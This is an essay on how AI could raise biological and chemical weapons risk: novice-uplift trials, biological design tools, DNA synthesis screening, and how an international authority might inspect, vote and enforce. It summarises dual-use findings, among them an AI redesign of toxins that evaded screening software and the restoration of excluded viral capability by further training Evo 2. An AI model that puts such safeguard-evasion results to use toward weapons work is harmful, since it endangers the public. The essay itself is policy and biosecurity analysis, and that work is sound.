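AI could increase the danger by teaching people who know little biology, speeding up experts' work, or designing new molecules and organisms. Most research on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that someone gains from AI compared with other tools, has focused on beginners.

The early studies took place at desks. OpenAI published one, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024, and Anthropic described another in its Claude 4 system card in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) was a larger study in which beginners worked on hard biology problems at a computer.

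The largest public trial in a real laboratory is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Its results are the odd ones out:

| Study | What people did | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat | Baseline | Up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; neither was statistically significant |
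| Anthropic (2025) | Wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score 25% | Average score 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Beginners solved biology problems on a computer | Baseline | About 4 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 beginners did practical work in a laboratory | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks |

Hong and colleagues recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI before randomly assigning them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The core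 tasks were to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, which together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

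AI did help people get further before they failed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. It did best with cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong suppliers. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think less of it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

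Five people with almost no experience finished the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet for guidance, which suggests that some beginners can do the work. However, the laboratory gave them every material they needed, and the virus could not spread or make anyone ill.

Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers, has proposed a trigger for pausing AI development that relies on trials of this kind. This trial would not have triggered a pause. Its results were published eight months after it began, and by then the developers had released newer models.

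Developers have added safeguards without waiting for conclusive results from trials like this. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with a basic scientific education who wanted to make a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies did so during 2025. Being unable to rule out a danger is very different from finding one, and a company has commercial reasons to present its product as both powerful and responsibly managed. But warning about its own product also has a downside for a company, since the filters annoy legitimate biologists.

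### Help for experts and states

A trained virologist would have noticed many of the wrong answers that misled the beginners, so AI may help experts more than beginners, although the evidence is thin. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students, but the differences could have been due to chance.

The best-known test of expert knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025. Its 322 questions cover problems that come up in virology laboratories, and are meant to test practical know-how that is hard to find in textbooks. Some depend on images. Expert virologists who could search the internet scored an average of 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, better than 94% of the experts. Yet models of about the same generation did little for the beginners in the laboratory trial a few months later,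 so a high score evidently does not ensure that a model will help a beginner do laboratory work.

Experts matter because they have already carried out attacks. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, though some of his colleagues disputed this. Such a person doesn't need help with basic technique, but AI might still save them time or help them work in a neighbouring field.

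Governments can hire experts, so for them AI would mainly reduce the number they need. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of what other countries learned about it came from a few who defected. A programme that used AI to do the same work with a few hundred people would have fewer potential defectors, and its purchases and buildings would be easier to hide. No trial has measured this effect, and it would be difficult to design one. Smaller programmes would make the lack of an inspectorate more of a problem, because size was one of the few things that revealed the old programmes.

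State programmes could also target farming or equipment instead of people. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures under the treaty should cover these threats too.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that specialise in proteins, genomes or other biological material. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that chatbots might let more people do what experts can already do, while biological design tools might let experts create something more harmful than anything in nature.

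The first widely reported warning came from chemistry in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company had their software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that nobody had described before. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many could have been produced or would have worked. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but it exposed a weakness in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which can name only chemicals that somebody already knows about. Members took decades to add the Novichok agents. The OPCW has since had a temporary group of scientists study AI, and its draft budget for 2026–27 proposed a new post covering AI, data science and knowledge management.

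AI models have now designed working viruses. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, used AI models called Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The team had deliberately excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data.

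General-purpose models are starting to do similar work. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests that November, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding to a target does not make a protein poisonous or infectious, and many medicines work this way. But the result weakens Sandbrink's distinction, because users need less specialist training if a chatbot can do the work of a design tool or operate one for them.

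The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3% had any safeguards against misuse. It also cites a finding that 23% of the most capable tools had high potential for misuse, and that most of those were fully open for anyone to copy and modify.

A treaty on frontier AI would miss many of the AI models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the protein model that won its developers a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody would have to report a training run of that size. The larger version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the draft would ban a run of that size. The draft treats the two models differently because of the compute used to train them, regardless of which could do more harm.

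### Do materials, skill and intent still stand in the way?

Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect that recruited trained scientists, tried for years to attack people with biological agents and failed. It turned to sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even the Soviet and American programmes struggled to move knowledge from one laboratory to another. Success depended on unwritten skills that teams built over years of working together and lost when they broke up.

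The laboratory trial supports the sceptics' argument about skill, at least for the models of 2025, but that argument is most likely to weaken on desk work. The models' help was most clearly inadequate with DNA sequences and shopping lists, and general-purpose models have since improved at that kind of task, as OpenAI's protein results suggest. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect. Their help with handwork should improve more slowly, but 60% of the people with AI sent the models pictures to analyse, and a model that interpreted them better would give better guidance.

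Attackers would still need materials, which a chatbot cannot provide and which are harder to get where suppliers check their customers, as some makers of synthetic DNA already do. Intent is harder to assess. Very few groups have ever tried to cause mass casualties with disease, and AI does not give anyone a motive to try. But the world has been protected partly because few people have had both the motive and the training. If AI supplied some of the training, that protection would weaken.

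The case for a new authority is weaker for chemical weapons than for biological ones. A nerve agent harms people near where it is released, so killing on the scale of a war takes tonnes of it. The OPCW is fairly good at finding such quantities when its members pay their dues. An infectious disease can keep spreading after a small release. If AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at one step in making a biological weapon, the chance of a catastrophe may still be tiny, but the possible harm is much larger than with a nerve agent, and no inspectors are responsible for looking for the laboratory.

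## How could one authority cover biological and chemical weapons as well as AI?

An AI authority could cover biological and chemical weapons in three ways, from narrowest to widest. It could control only what AI contributes to these weapons, by testing models for dangerous knowledge and setting rules for design tools and the data that go into them. It could also exchange information with the OPCW, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention and the companies that make DNA to order. Or it could take over control of all weapons of mass destruction, as Guerreschi believes the 1946 authority would eventually have done.

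Suppose a small Danish company applies for a licence. It has built a model that designs the protein shells of viruses, which gene therapists use to carry healthy genes into a patient's cells. A good shell reaches the right cells and escapes the immune system, and both properties could also make a harmful virus worse. The company trained the model on public data with 3 × 10^22 FLOP and wants to let anyone download it.

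### Controlling only what AI adds

The authority would first need a reason to look at the model. MIRI's draft treaty would have required the company to report a training run of this size, but it gives inspectors no biological test to apply. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the figure for other models. That rule would not have covered the Danish model, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An authority would do better to ask what a model is for and what data the developer used than to count operations.

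Testing a biological design tool is harder than testing a chatbot, which examiners can question and grade. The tool produces a sequence of letters, and the only sure way to learn whether a design works is to make it. Examiners who made a dangerous virus to test a licence application would be creating the hazard they were supposed to prevent, and a hostile government might accuse them of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. They would have to use harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, or compare the tool's predictions with published experiments, and either method would give them indirect evidence at best.

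Rules on data would take effect earlier. The most worrying data connect a pathogen's genetic sequence with how well it spreads or evades immunity. An authority could make laboratories keep this small share of biological data behind controlled access and leave the rest open. The Evo researchers similarly left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of their training data. This protection weakens once a model is public. In 2025, other researchers further trained Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been left out and recovered some of the ability its makers had tried to exclude.

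The Danish company would probably get a licence with conditions. It could offer the model on its own servers to registered researchers and log what they designed, but could not release it for download. The authority would then have to decide which researchers to trust. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* points out that use of a biological tool "tells almost nothing about the user's intent". The paper describes how Anthropic tried to judge intent in a set of misuse cases it published in September 2026. Anthropic considered whether the work involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic, the user's country, the standing of their institution, how mature their research was, and whether they had hidden their identity or location. In one case, its safeguards let the user have the information because the research had peaceful uses and focused on weakening a pathogen (attenuation), which vaccine makers often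 want to do.

The main advantage of this degree of coverage is that governments could write it into an AI treaty without changing any other treaty. But licensing a new tool would not control the hundreds that people can already download, or a laboratory that works without AI. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems of prevention. Their fourth problem, DNA synthesis and the regulation of laboratories, would fall outside the remit of an authority that covered only AI.

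### Exchanging information with other bodies

The company's log would show what a researcher designed but not what they did next, which a DNA supplier might know. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist reviews the order and can ask questions or refuse it.

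Suppliers of synthetic DNA in the United States screened voluntarily until 5 November 2026, when the government published a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and should be fully in force by October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to checked screening real progress.

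Most of the criticism in Wang is about what the U.S. DNA screening policy covers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that suppliers need not screen sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, and that someone could divide an order among several companies. The policy also binds only researchers with federal money, though Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines, and that someone could alter a pathogen in many ways without making its DNA from scratch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to run the system, has little time and no assurance of enough money. Congress could extend the rules to privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the legislative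 text already exists.

An international authority could help most with orders divided among several suppliers. No single supplier can notice such an order, but an authority that received encrypted records from suppliers in many countries could. It might work like the sealed rooms proposed for data centres, where a computer compares confidential records and reveals only the matches. The authority could also pass information from the makers of design tools to the makers of screening software. This has already happened once without an authority. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. The team, which worked only on computers, warned the software makers in confidence, and most had improved their programs before the results were published. The improved programs still missed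 about 3% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

The authority would have to decide how much to publish about suppliers' screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a plan from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a target for more than 80% of suppliers of DNA and desktop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also sets a target for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But Monrad and colleagues want published information to leave enough doubt that an attacker cannot easily find the suppliers that would let an order through. An international register of approved suppliers would make that doubt harder to preserve, because anyone could look for the companies missing from it. The authority could give the list only to buyers with verified accounts, but this would make life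 harder for the honest small laboratories that Monrad and colleagues also want to protect.

Screening may not need a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks American rules could spread through trade. A supplier in Asia that wanted American customers would have to meet American standards, whatever its own government thought. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it would leave out suppliers that sell only at home, which are the ones an international agreement would most need to reach.

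The OPCW would be a useful but slow partner on chemical weapons. If the authority discovered that design tools were producing a new family of nerve agents, it could tell the OPCW's scientists, and member states could add the family to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Adding the Novichok agents took about 20 months, from the first formal proposal in October 2018 until the change took effect in June 2020, even though one had already been used in Britain.

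The Biological Weapons Convention has almost nobody to receive such a warning. António Guterres told its members in December 2026 that they had no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times. The working group on strengthening the convention has spent much of its time designing one. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agreed in February that a committee of up to 25 experts should write its reports, but they could not agree on whether the text should name other organisations the scientists might talk to, such as the World Health Organization. Some delegates wanted to avoid duplicating other bodies' work, and others thought no list could be complete. The delegates also left open whether an observer from another organisation would have to be a citizen of a member state. An AI authority that wanted a formal link would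 have to settle the same arguments, and it would be a much more controversial partner than the WHO.

The authority's licences could also cause a dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments were still deeply divided over transfers in August, with some asking for easier access and others defending their right to refuse. A government whose researchers could not download the Danish model could cite this as a new example of restricted access.

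If the links worked, the Danish case would go further than a log. The licence would require the company to send samples of its designs to the makers of screening software before launch. When a customer ordered DNA that matched a worrying design, the supplier could ask the authority whether the customer was a registered user of the model. A yes or no would be enough, so neither side would have to hand over its records. If the answer was no, the authority could alert the customer's government. It could do little more, because the government might itself be the customer and the authority would have no right to visit the laboratory.

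### One body for all weapons of mass destruction

The widest degree would give the authority that right. It would employ the chemical and nuclear inspectors now at the OPCW and the IAEA, and would have to create a biological inspectorate from scratch. In the Danish case, one organisation would hold the licence and the records of the suspicious order and the customer's laboratory equipment purchases. It could send a team to investigate, or could find in its chemical files that the same customer had recently bought an ingredient of a nerve agent.

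To transfer these powers, governments would have to change three treaties with very different rules:

| Treaty | Present inspectorate | What an amendment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA | A majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member then on the IAEA's board |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW | A majority of members with no vote against, then ratification by everyone who voted for it |
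| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Acceptance by a majority; it binds only the members that accept it |

Any one of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could therefore block the transfer by voting no. Supporters could instead write a new treaty and let the existing ones fall out of use. Unless nearly every country joined, the new treaty's members would answer to one inspectorate and all other countries to another.

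The new body would also have to do work that nobody does now, because the IAEA does not inspect the nuclear powers' warheads. An authority over "all weapons of mass destruction" would have to either control those warheads or leave out the most destructive weapons. So this degree would require nuclear disarmament as well as a merger of existing agencies.

### The disarmament organisation of 1961–62

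In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a single inspectorate for every kind of weapon. Their negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, published joint principles for general and complete disarmament, under which countries would get rid of nuclear, chemical, bacteriological and other weapons of mass destruction, along with most of their ordinary forces. An International Disarmament Organization within the UN would check each step, and its inspectors could go wherever they needed to, without restriction or veto. The General Assembly welcomed the principles unanimously.

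The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva in March 1962. It had three stages over four years and would have eliminated chemical and biological weapons, along with nuclear ones, in the second stage. The American outline followed in April, with two stages of three years each and a third of no fixed length. In the first stage, members would have studied how to eliminate chemical and biological weapons. In the second, they would have stopped production and halved their stocks, and in the third they would have destroyed the rest.

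The negotiators had already left their worst disagreement out of the joint principles. Both sides would let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed. The Americans also wanted inspectors to count the weapons each country kept, because destroying missiles proves little if nobody knows how many remain. The Soviet Union called this spying. The American draft proposed a compromise in which each country would divide its territory into zones. A few more zones, chosen by the other side, would open to inspectors as disarmament advanced, so no country would have to reveal everything while it was still fully armed. The Soviet Union rejected this too, and the talks produced no treaty.

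Governments made progress only after they split the package into separate negotiations. The partial test ban came in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Also in 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because armies relied on them less and a ban might be acceptable without inspectors. As a result, the world got a biological treaty in 1972, 21 years before the chemical one, but with nobody to enforce it.

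### What happened in Iraq

A combined inspectorate has worked in one country, under compulsion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and UNSCOM helped it choose and reach sites. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. In 1996 it also demolished a biological weapons factory that Iraq had claimed made animal feed.

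UNSCOM and the IAEA benefited from working together in Iraq, where they shared aircraft, interpreters and a monitoring centre in Baghdad. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found boxes of papers on its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile work. From 1996 UNSCOM and the IAEA ran a joint office that received notice of any sale to Iraq of equipment that could help make weapons, so exporters did not have to decide which kind of weapon a pump or furnace might be for. An AI authority and its partners could copy that office fairly easily.

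Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its operations to spy on the Iraqi government. UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back. Chemical, biological and missile inspections stopped for nearly four years. The IAEA's inspectors had left too, but they returned in January 2000 to check Iraq's declared nuclear material, because Iraq had a separate safeguards agreement with the agency.

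The Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA. Its inspectors were UN employees and answered to no government. Between November 2002 and March 2003 they made 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under supervision. They found no sign that Iraq had restarted its chemical or biological programmes, but told the Council that they could not yet account for everything it had once had. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American investigators who later searched the country found no stockpiles.

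UNMOVIC is the best evidence that one organisation can competently inspect for several kinds of weapon. It is weaker evidence for a permanent world authority, because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the UN Security Council could order it to open any building, which no government would agree to in peacetime.

Blix then led an independent commission on weapons of mass destruction, funded mostly by Sweden, which published *Weapons of Terror* in 2006. The commission recommended separate bodies rather than a single authority: the IAEA and the OPCW would continue, the Biological Weapons Convention would get a permanent secretariat, and the Security Council would keep a small technical unit with a list of trained inspectors it could send out when needed. UNMOVIC already had the people and files for such a unit, so the request was modest. But the permanent members never agreed to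 make UNMOVIC permanent, and the Council closed it in June 2007 without replacing it.

### The American plan for AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had opposed inspections under the convention since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. The next day, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The two positions are compatible if AI is used to verify compliance with the convention but no international body oversees AI itself.

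The plan has produced very little. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it and that the White House published no document explaining it. The American delegation submitted no paper for the working group's meeting that December. It held a lunchtime event on 15 December that was to answer the question "What exactly is AI?", according to the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025).

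Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. According to The Trench, he suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect and trace outbreaks, and improve the screening of DNA orders. Most of these uses would help governments at home. He returned to verification only in the last paragraph of the speech and did not connect it to AI. The panel avoided questions about how anyone would prove that such a system was reliable.

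In the working group's 2026 sessions, American delegates argued about the wording on verification, but CBW Events' daily accounts of both sessions record no American proposal for an AI verification system. Delegates already clearly agreed that the convention's 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification. In February the United States proposed to limit that group's work on verification to the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have, CBW Events reports. Many delegations resisted, partly because other articles also contain prohibitions. In August the Americans raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that week delegates had settled almost all the text on what the new group might discuss.

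Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could improve how members collect, compare and interpret information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. NTI is starting a pilot project to test whether AI can detect signs of illicit work. It also recommends four changes that need no AI: better annual reports, a recognised process for assessing how well each country complies, a stronger support unit and regular reviews of new science.

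A rough calculation shows why software alone could not reliably identify weapons laboratories. If the world had 10,000 laboratories worth watching and ten of them worked on weapons, a very good system might flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. That would mean nine true alarms and about a hundred false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. An inspectorate could visit all 109 flagged laboratories in a year. Without one, governments would have no way to establish which alarms were right.

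Acting on such evidence can go badly wrong. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite pictures and a soil sample seemed to connect it with weapons. Lewis calls these biological weapons, but the American claim concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The evidence did not hold up well. An inspection might have settled the question, but Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

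### One inspectorate or several

Supporters of a single body can point to weapons that existing bodies do not fully cover. A toxin such as ricin is a poison made by a living thing, so both the chemical and the biological conventions ban it as a weapon. Ricin is on the OPCW's schedules. A new toxic protein designed with AI would also be banned as a weapon under both treaties, but it would not be on the schedules, and no biological inspectorate exists to look for it. As models get better at designing proteins, more potential weapons will fall into this gap, and a single inspectorate could not leave them to another body.

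A single authority could also share its scarcest staff, the people who understand AI. Every inspectorate will need them, and none can match what AI companies pay. Much of the other work is common to all weapons, including interviewing people, studying satellite images and trade records, and handling samples securely. But sharing has limits, because an engineer who can judge a centrifuge hall may be no use in a vaccine factory. UNSCOM kept separate teams for chemical, biological and missile work, and data centre inspectors would have even less in common with any of these specialists.

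A combined authority would also give negotiators more to disagree about. Disagreement has already slowed talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, which cover only one kind of weapon. Some members care most about a new science body and others about help with peaceful biology, so delegates have insisted on developing the two together, and each has delayed the other. CBW Events reports that in August some delegates privately wondered whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who writes its reports, thinks an obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an older and simpler treaty that bans the use of these weapons. One advantage would be that it doesn't promise scientific cooperation, so negotiators wouldn't have to balance that against weapons control. Lewis similarly argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder. Lewis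 would ask what AI requires beyond existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and would keep the UN out of the opening talks.

The danger that one failure would spread to everything seems to me the stronger objection.

If the OPCW has to stop work because the United States has not paid its dues, nuclear inspectors can carry on, but in a merged body the same shortfall would halt both kinds of inspection. Separation also helped in Iraq, where nuclear inspectors returned nearly three years before the others. Withdrawal from a combined treaty would be even worse, because a government that left to train a forbidden AI model would also free itself from inspections for nerve agents and enriched uranium.

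Having separate bodies is an advantage only if they cooperate, and they can do so at short notice if they have prepared. In August 2013 a UN team was in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks when rockets filled with sarin hit the suburbs. The UN kept no inspectors of its own, so the team consisted of chemical inspectors from the OPCW and medical experts from the WHO. It collected samples, examined survivors and confirmed the use of sarin within four weeks. The three organisations could work together because they had signed agreements in the preceding years on sharing staff and equipment.

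An AI authority could make agreements with the OPCW and the IAEA to share warnings about new designs, keep joint trade records and lend specialists. The members of each body would have to approve these agreements, but they would not have to amend a treaty. Coverage of biological weapons would remain weak, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation that could sign such an agreement or lend inspectors.

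## Who would control the authority, and how would its decisions be enforced?

An authority could have good evidence of a forbidden training run and still do nothing, because its members would have to vote first. The hardest votes would concern great powers. For example, if Chinese intelligence suspected that an American company was secretly training a banned model in Virginia, China might ask for a challenge inspection and the United States might object.

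### One inspection under three voting rules

The draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require eight of the fifteen council members to approve an inspection. If China requested an inspection of an American data centre, and Russia sided with China while Britain and France sided with the United States, China would need the votes of six of the ten elected members. If the United States requested an inspection of a Chinese data centre and the same countries took the same sides, it would need five. Elected members would serve for two years, with half the seats up for election each year, so the result might depend on when a government made its request.

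Several details of the draft favour the accused. It could vote in its own case, and abstentions would help it, because approving an inspection takes a majority of the whole council. At the OPCW, neither the accuser nor the accused votes, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. On a council of fifteen, that rule would require twelve objections. The accused would also have to approve the inspectors, and the draft does not specify what would happen if it rejected all of them.

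Under the later agreement by Scher and colleagues, China's request would fail at once because both China and the United States would have to agree to an inspection. China would still receive everything the technical body learned, and could keep investigating with its own spies and satellites. The agreement restores the great-power veto that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. One argument for accepting this is that the United States would probably refuse an unwelcome inspection whatever the rules were.

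Guerreschi proposes weighting votes by population and GDP in the assembly that would write the charter. That assembly could choose a different rule for the finished authority. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative says GDP's weight would gradually fall to zero but gives no formula. If the authority kept the rule, every country joined, and population and GDP counted equally at first, the United States would start with about 15% of the votes, China 17% and India 11%. Once only population counted, the United States would have 4%, China 17% and India 18%. The United States could not block the inspection alone at any stage.

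Voters would directly elect a fifth of the assembly's delegates, and a lottery would choose another twentieth, so some American delegates might even vote for the inspection. But if only one of the United States and China joined, the initiative would suspend that country's membership, and it would have no vote until the other joined.

| Rule | China asks to inspect an American site | The United States asks to inspect a Chinese site | Both ask to inspect an Indian site |
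|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-member council, majority vote | Needs six of the ten elected members | Needs five of the ten elected members | Needs six more votes |
| Council of the United States and China | The United States blocks it | China blocks it | Goes ahead |
| Votes weighted by population and GDP | The United States has about 15% of the vote, later 4% | China has about 17% throughout | The two have about 32%, later 21%, and need allies |

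India would be better off under the majority or weighted rule, since the United States and China would have to persuade other countries. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that weighted voting makes powerful states easier to recruit, but leaves weaker ones more open to exploitation and tends to lower compliance. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, does not weight votes, and the United States has not joined. Weighted voting can also restore a veto if the threshold is high enough. At the International Monetary Fund, major changes need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5%.

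### Could the authority itself become the danger?

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. Guerreschi applies a similar definition to the 1946 plan and concludes that a body with sole control of atomic weapons would have been a world government. The same argument applies to an AI authority. People can sometimes vote out a bad national government, sue it or move abroad, but nobody could move out of reach of a world authority. If it alone had the most capable AI, there might be no alliance of countries strong enough to resist it, and whoever captured it might keep power permanently.

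This objection is strongest against MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. It also applies to Guerreschi's plan, where one agency would enforce bans worldwide while a laboratory in the same organisation tried to lead the field. Some of the regulated companies could also gain early influence over the regulator. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, which sets out the plan, offers temporary "economic and political advantages" to the first seven states and private AI laboratories to join.

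MIRI's agency would have neither an army nor frontier AI, so it would not be a world government in Weber's sense. The bigger worry is that a few members would control it. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China could amend the whole agreement alone, while other members could only send recommendations. A country that disliked the new rules would have to give up its large chip clusters before it left, and could still face military action afterwards. Under the book's treaty, any member could block an amendment, which would make it difficult to seize power by changing the text but also hard to correct a power that had turned out to be dangerous.

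Scher and colleagues defend the agreement's surveillance by arguing that, on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might then control it. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. But the agreement would impose the surveillance now, and people who think superintelligence is far off would be accepting it to protect against a distant danger.

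The safeguards in these designs protect much better against abuse by the director-general than against abuse by countries with permanent seats. The director-general could serve at most two four-year terms, and under the book's treaty two-thirds of the council could remove the director-general sooner. But the permanent members would keep their seats indefinitely, as would the United States and China in the later version.

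Neither MIRI draft includes a court. The council would approve inspections, decide who had broken the treaty and choose the response. A member could complain to the council, but a scientist whose research the agency had banned would have nobody independent to appeal to. National courts might provide some of this protection. In 2001 the UN Security Council made governments freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom it linked to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on his assets because he had never been able to answer the evidence, and the Security Council then created an ombudsperson to hear such complaints. MIRI's agency would also rely on national governments to punish researchers, so judges could protect them in the same way, but only in countries with independent courts.

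Whistleblower protection would mostly help the authority watch governments and companies. The drafts protect people who report violations of the treaty or a serious risk of human extinction. They do not clearly cover an inspector who reports that a colleague is selling a company's secrets. Adding protection for such inspectors would be easy, but their reports should go to someone outside the authority.

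Separate agencies would make it harder for a laboratory to approve its own models, but they would help less if one group of governments controlled them all. Guerreschi also proposes paying dividends from the laboratory to member states and directly to their citizens. This would give more people a reason to support the authority but no say over what it did, and whoever could withhold a country's dividends could use them to put pressure on it. Elected delegates would be a better check, provided they could see the authority's files and dismiss its leaders.

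### From a complaint to an air strike

The two MIRI drafts have almost the same enforcement rules. A dispute could go through these steps:

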